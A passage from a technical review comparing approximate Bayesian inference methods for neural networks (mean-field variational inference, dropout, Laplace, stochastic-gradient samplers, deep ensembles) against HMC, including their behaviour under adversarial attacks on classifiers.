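*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that this second error is general in Bayesian linear regression when all weights have the same prior variance. Averaged over the training inputs, the mean-field variance is never below the exact one. The paper also describes a high-dimensional case in which training hardly reduces the mean-field variance. The example above becomes a similar case if its two inputs are replaced with $P$ inputs, each equal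 to $1/\sqrt P$. The prior variance of the prediction is then 1 and the exact posterior variance is $1/101$, but the mean-field variance is $1/(1+100/P)$, which is about 0.99 with 10,000 inputs.

In this setting, cooling the posterior multiplies the mean-field variance by $T$, which can bring predictions on familiar inputs closer to the exact ones. Odgers and colleagues therefore argue that crude inference can make a cold posterior look better even if the prior and likelihood are right, though their proof covers only linear models.

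### Too little uncertainty between clusters

Foong and colleagues found a related limitation in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Let $\psi(a_i(x))$ be the output of hidden unit $i$, $w_i$ its output weight and $b$ the output bias. If the output weights are independent, then for any fixed first layer

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=\sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\psi\bigl(a_i(x)\bigr)^2+\mathrm{Var}[b]$$

Each term in the sum is a convex function of $x$, so the total is convex too. The variance at a point between two clusters of data therefore can't exceed the larger of the variances at the clusters. This bound also applies to Monte Carlo dropout when it doesn't drop any inputs, because the first layer is then fixed.

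In mean-field inference the first layer is random as well, and the bound is weaker. On certain lines, such as one between two clusters on opposite sides of the origin and equally far from it, the variance between the two ends is at most the sum of the variances at those ends. If the variance is 0.01 at each cluster, it can't exceed 0.02 anywhere between them. Changing the prior or the optimiser doesn't remove the bound, because it holds for every distribution in the family.

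*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) uses a network of two hidden units to explain the problem. Many such networks fit both clusters but bend at different places in the gap. Moving the bend without spoiling the fit requires changing several weights together, because independent random changes also disturb the predictions at the clusters.

To check that exact inference behaves differently, Foong and colleagues trained networks with 50 hidden units on two clusters of points in a plane. They compared the approximations with HMC and with the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network, for which exact inference is possible. HMC and the Gaussian process gave almost identical predictions, with much more uncertainty in the gap between the clusters than near the data. Mean-field inference and dropout were as confident in the gap as at the clusters, so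 the approximation is clearly at fault here.

### Whether depth restores flexibility

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, replied that these results concern shallow networks. With more layers, independent weights can produce correlated effects. For example, a network might predict $u(v_1x_1+v_2x_2)$, where $v_1$ is almost certainly 1, $v_2$ is almost certainly −1, and $u$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The prediction's variance is close to 0 at (1, 1) and close to 4 at (1, −1), although all three weights are independent. A single layer of independent weights can't produce this pattern.

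They proved that, under mild conditions, a regression network with two hidden layers and independent weights can come arbitrarily close to any posterior prediction if the second layer is wide enough. But they stress that variational inference may not find such a solution. The solution may need an enormous width and very small weight variances, and both could lower the ELBO. It may also be hard to choose a prior over weights that gives the desired prior over functions, and the best ELBO for the weights need not be the best for the functions.

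To see what real posteriors look like, Farquhar and colleagues used HMC to sample networks of different depths, each with about 1,000 parameters, on a toy two-class problem. They fitted two Gaussians to the samples around one peak, one with correlations between parameters and one without. Leaving out the correlations made the fit much worse in shallow networks but barely affected it in deep ones. The comparison covers only one peak at a time, so it does not show that a single Gaussian can approximate the whole posterior.

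On ImageNet, they compared published results for two versions of SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights visited during training. One version includes some correlations and the other includes none:

| Network | Correlations | Accuracy | Test loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | none | 78.6% | 0.86 | 4.6% |
| DenseNet-161 | some | 78.6% | 0.83 | 2.0% |
| ResNet-152 | none | 80.0% | 0.86 | 5.7% |
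| ResNet-152 | some | 79.1% | 0.82 | 2.8% |

Farquhar and colleagues describe the two versions as similar, which is fair for accuracy, but including correlations cut the ECE by half or more. In another pair of methods, the one without correlations had the lower ECE (2.9% against 8.0%), though they also differ in how they train the network.

Foong and colleagues tested deeper networks on the two clusters and found that depth did not solve the problem. Between the clusters, the standard deviation under mean-field inference or dropout was often about a tenth of the exact value. At the clusters it was somewhat too large, as in the regression with two weights. They also started variational inference from a distribution that already had the right uncertainty in the gap. Maximising the ELBO removed that uncertainty, so the objective causes at least part of the problem.

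The errors can matter in practice. Foong and colleagues used each method to select which examples to label in a dataset on ship engines. They started with five labelled examples and added 50, each time the one with the most uncertain prediction. With one hidden layer, the Gaussian process reached a test error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 when the examples were random. Mean-field inference reached 0.94 with selected examples, close to the error of about 1 from always predicting zero, and 0.15 with random ones. It had skipped whole clusters near the centre of the data. With four hidden layers, mean-field inference did about as well with selected examples as with random ones (0.31 against 0.32), while the Gaussian process's error was still less than a third of its error with random examples.

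Foong and colleagues compared approximate predictions with exact ones on small regression problems, while Farquhar and colleagues relied largely on classification benchmarks. A method can score well on a benchmark such as ImageNet even if its uncertainty estimates are very different from those the exact posterior would give.

### Wide networks that ignore the data

Greater width can make mean-field inference worse. In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker and others (2022) proved that as a regression network gets wider, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation approach those of the prior. Their proof applies to networks with an odd activation function, such as tanh, for which $\psi(-a)=-\psi(a)$.

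The case of one hidden layer shows why. Let

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}v_i\tanh(u_i x)$$

with a standard normal prior on every weight. Suppose the approximation moves the mean of $v_i$ to $a_i$ and the mean of $u_i$ to $b_i$. The Kullback–Leibler penalty is then at least $\sum_i(a_i^2+b_i^2)/2$. Because the weights are independent and tanh is odd with a slope of at most 1, unit $i$ adds at most $|a_ib_i||x|/\sqrt M$ to the average output. Since $|a_ib_i|\le(a_i^2+b_i^2)/2$,

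$$\bigl|\mathbb E[f(x)]\bigr|\le\frac{|x|\,\mathrm{KL}}{\sqrt M}$$

However wide the network is, a better fit can justify only a limited penalty for moving the weights away from the prior. Suppose there are 100 examples with inputs between −1 and 1, targets of 1 or −1, and a noise variance of 1. Leaving the weights at the prior incurs no penalty and gives an expected loss of at most 100, apart from a constant, so the best approximation has a penalty of at most 100. With a million hidden units, the average prediction of that approximation is at most 0.1 in size, far from any of the targets. The exact posterior can still fit the data, because in the limit of infinite width it becomes the posterior of a Gaussian process, which can.

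Coker and others acknowledge that their bounds are too loose for networks of ordinary size, and that the result need not hold for activation functions that aren't odd, such as the ReLU. The variational image classifiers in the earlier tests plainly learned from their data. But the theorem shows that making a network wide enough to represent the right answer, as Farquhar and colleagues do in their proof, can also make the ELBO favour a useless one.

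### Dropout and the Laplace approximation

In Monte Carlo dropout, the amount of noise depends on the dropout rate, which the practitioner usually fixes in advance. A model with one weight and a dropout rate of one half predicts $wx$ half the time and 0 otherwise, so the standard deviation of its prediction is as large as the mean, whether the model was trained on ten examples or ten million. Foong and colleagues cite Osband and others, who showed more generally that duplicating the training data does not change the dropout prediction, and that in a linear model the uncertainty doesn't fall as data accumulate unless someone changes the dropout rate or the regularisation.

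The Laplace approximation does respond to the amount of data, because more data make the peak of the posterior sharper. But it replaces the posterior with a Gaussian, and the result depends on how one writes the model. In the earlier example of a coin that landed heads three times, the exact forecast for the next toss is 0.8. The posterior density for the chance of heads is highest at 1, the edge of the allowed range, so there is no Gaussian to fit around the peak. If one works with the logit of that chance, the peak is at 1.39 with a variance of 1.25, and the forecast is about 0.76.

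A network with a million weights has a curvature matrix with $10^{12}$ entries, so practitioners simplify it. Some keep only the diagonal, which treats the weights as independent and brings back the limits that Foong and colleagues proved for shallow networks. They report that David MacKay noted in 1992 that the Laplace approximation needed the full matrix for uncertainty to increase away from the data. Even the full matrix describes only one peak of the posterior, and Izmailov and colleagues saw three seemingly separate peaks when they plotted a slice through three samples from a single HMC run.

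### Stochastic-gradient sampling and deep ensembles

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, give the update for SGLD, which in its simplest form adds noise to an ordinary training step:

$$w\leftarrow w-\epsilon\,\nabla\tilde U(w)+\mathcal N(0,\,2\epsilon)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\tilde U$ estimates the negative log posterior from a small batch of data. Stochastic-gradient HMC adds momentum, so that successive steps tend to continue in the same direction.

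Both samplers are biased, because they skip the check that proper HMC uses to correct for its finite steps, which sometimes rejects a move, and because small batches add noise to the gradient. Suppose the true posterior for one weight is Gaussian with variance 1, and the batch gradient has an error with standard deviation 5. With a step size of 0.1, SGLD settles at a variance of 2.4. A step size of 0.001 reduces the variance to 1.01, but the sampler then needs about a hundred times as many steps to produce an independent sample.

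Samplers that move slowly tend to return similar networks. Kim and colleagues say this lack of diversity is why deep ensembles usually have better accuracy and uncertainty estimates than samplers when training time doesn't matter. They write each weight matrix as a product of several matrices, which changes the sampler's path, and report more varied samples with no extra computation per prediction.

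The members of a deep ensemble differ because they start training from different random weights. In logistic regression with weight decay, the loss has a single minimum, so every member ends at the same weights and the ensemble shows no uncertainty about them, no matter how little data there is. In a neural network the members do end at different weights, but the ensemble counts them equally even if the peak one of them found holds very little of the posterior probability, and adding members does not correct this.

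### How close each method comes to HMC

Izmailov and colleagues measured how far the cheaper methods were from their HMC predictions on CIFAR-10. Agreement is the share of test images on which two methods choose the same class. Total variation measures the difference between their probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac12\sum_{k}\bigl|\hat p(k\mid x_i)-p(k\mid x_i)\bigr|$$

A value of 0.1 means that, on an average image, turning one prediction into the other requires moving a tenth of the probability between classes. The first row compares one HMC chain with the other two.

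| Method | Agreement | TV | Agreement, corrupted images | TV, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical steps | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 92.0% | 0.109 | 79.0% | 0.203 |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field variational | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
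| Ordinary network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |

Deep ensembles came closer to HMC than variational inference did on every measure, and about as close as SGLD did. The sampler that Wenzel and colleagues used in their work on cold posteriors came about as close as deep ensembles and SGLD, with a total variation distance from HMC of 0.111. Izmailov and colleagues warn against judging true Bayesian networks by how well stochastic-gradient samplers or variational inference perform.

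The comparison with HMC supports the complaint that many tests were unfair, but it also limits what we can expect from better inference. The cyclical sampler was the closest to HMC on corrupted images, but it was less accurate on them than SGLD (76.4% against 78.8%). The comparison covers one network and one dataset, and it omits Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation. Agreement also partly reflects accuracy, since two methods that both classify an image correctly must agree on it.

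### How far to trust HMC

HMC would be a poor standard for comparison if it had not converged. Izmailov and colleagues checked its convergence with a statistic called $\hat R$, which compares the variance of the pooled chains with the average variance within a chain. $\hat R$ is close to 1 if the chains explore the same distribution, and a common threshold is 1.1. With three long chains, a quantity passes if its chain averages vary by no more than about a quarter of its spread within a chain.

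About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 passed, and 98% of those on film reviews. Most weights passed too, but some had very large values of $\hat R$, so the chains were sampling different distributions over the weights. The chains' predictions can still match, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function.

Other checks were also encouraging. For a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains were only slightly better than one. Izmailov and colleagues also generated data for a small regression problem with a network drawn from the prior, and two chains gave almost identical predictions. But 9% of the probabilities on CIFAR-10 failed the test, and one chain disagreed with the other two on 6% of the images. Even passing would not prove convergence, because every chain could miss the same region of the posterior, and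 Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no test can rule this out.

The other limitation is the amount of computation HMC needs. The step size on CIFAR-10 had to be tiny, because the share of moves that HMC would accept fell from 72% to 46% with steps five times as long, and to 12.5% with steps 50 times as long. Even with 512 processors, the experiment was limited to a 20-layer network and 41,000 training images. The HMC networks that other researchers attacked were smaller or came from much shorter runs, so their failures show that HMC as people usually run it does not stop attacks, but are weaker evidence about the exact posterior of a large network.

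### Attacks on models with better inference

Gaussian processes avoid sampling. In regression the posterior has an exact formula, and in classification the approximations are much milder than for a neural network. Grosse and others (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, attacked Gaussian process classifiers and found altered inputs that the classifiers got wrong without showing suspicious confidence or uncertainty.

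An exact calculation shows how this can happen. Many Gaussian processes treat nearby inputs as similar. If one has a prior variance of 1 and a length scale of 3 (the distance over which similarity fades), and it learns the exact value at a single training point, then its variance at distance $r$ from that point is $1-e^{-r^2/9}$. On the two spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, a typical new point was about 1.2 from the nearest training point, and an attacker had to move it only 0.18 to reach an error. The variance is 0.15 before the move and at most 0.19 after. If the model is confident enough to classify new points, it is nearly as confident about the attacked ones.

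Better inference can still improve robustness. Blaas and others (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, showed how to calculate, to any chosen precision, the lowest and highest class probability over all allowed changes to an input. Their experiments on a synthetic dataset, spam emails and some MNIST digits suggested that more accurate approximations of the posterior made the classifier more robust.

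Bekasov and Murray (2018) went back to the spheres in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, using a linear model and labels without noise. They found advantages for Bayesian methods over non-Bayesian ones, but also open problems in extending them to deep networks. A linear model can separate the spheres only if its inputs are suitable features, such as the squares of the coordinates. Suppose the model assigns a point to the outer sphere when

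$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i x_i^2>1$$

and the posterior gives each $\alpha_i$ an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.2. At a random point on the inner sphere, the sum has mean 0.8 and a standard deviation of only about 0.015, because the errors in 500 coefficients mostly cancel. Practically every sampled model classifies the point correctly. At a point on one of the coordinate axes, the sum depends on a single coefficient and its standard deviation is 0.2, so 16% of the models are wrong.

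An attacker who knows one sampled model can look for an axis whose coefficient is above 1 and find inputs that this model gets wrong with full confidence. The average over sampled models still gives the right answer on these inputs, with a probability of 0.84, and its lower confidence is a useful warning. But a single model with every coefficient at 0.8 would make no mistakes, so robustness doesn't require averaging even here. The warning appears because the chosen features suit the task. The Gaussian process, which used only distances, gave almost no warning.

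### Finding the cause of a failure

A bad result can come from the prior, the likelihood, the approximation, the optimiser or the way researchers tested the network. In his thesis, Farquhar describes an optimisation problem in variational inference that is separate from the problem of missing correlations. If a million weights have independent Gaussian distributions with standard deviation 0.01, nearly every sampled network lies almost exactly 10 units from the mean, on a thin shell that he calls a soap bubble. Samples scattered this widely make the training gradients noisy. A modified distribution that keeps samples closer to the mean reduces the noise, even though it represents correlations no better.

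Farquhar concludes that an approximation can be severe in one setting and mild in another, so researchers can't judge it apart from the network, the data and the decision it is meant to support. He suggests measuring how useful the predictions are on tasks that depend on good uncertainty estimates. These measurements help researchers choose a method, but they don't identify the cause of a failure.

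An experiment could separate the causes by making the prior and likelihood correct. Researchers would draw a network from the prior, use it to label a set of inputs and train on those labels. They would do this for many such networks, because exact Bayesian predictions are calibrated only on average over the prior. For each one they would compare long HMC runs, the cheaper approximations and a point estimate, all with the same architecture and data. They would then attack the averaged predictions with both gradient-based and gradient-free methods, giving the attacker access to the training data and the model but not to the network that produced the labels. Because that network can label any input, they would know the correct answer for every altered input as well. The comparisons would point to different causes:

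| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| HMC is miscalibrated on the generated labels, with or without an attack | Incomplete sampling or an error in the code |
| HMC is calibrated, but a cheaper method isn't | The approximation or its optimiser |
| HMC does well on generated labels but badly on real ones | The prior or the likelihood |
| HMC gives the correct label for an altered input, but the test counts it as wrong | The test's assumption that small changes never alter the label |

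Researchers could separate the effects of the prior from those of the likelihood by generating labels from a different prior while keeping the original one in the model, and then doing the same with the label noise. Wenzel and colleagues did part of this experiment when they generated data from the prior to check their sampler, as did Izmailov and colleagues when they compared HMC chains, but neither study attacked the resulting networks. HMC would limit the full experiment to fairly small networks, but the experiment could still show whether exact averaging resists attacks when the model is right, which tests on photographs can't show.
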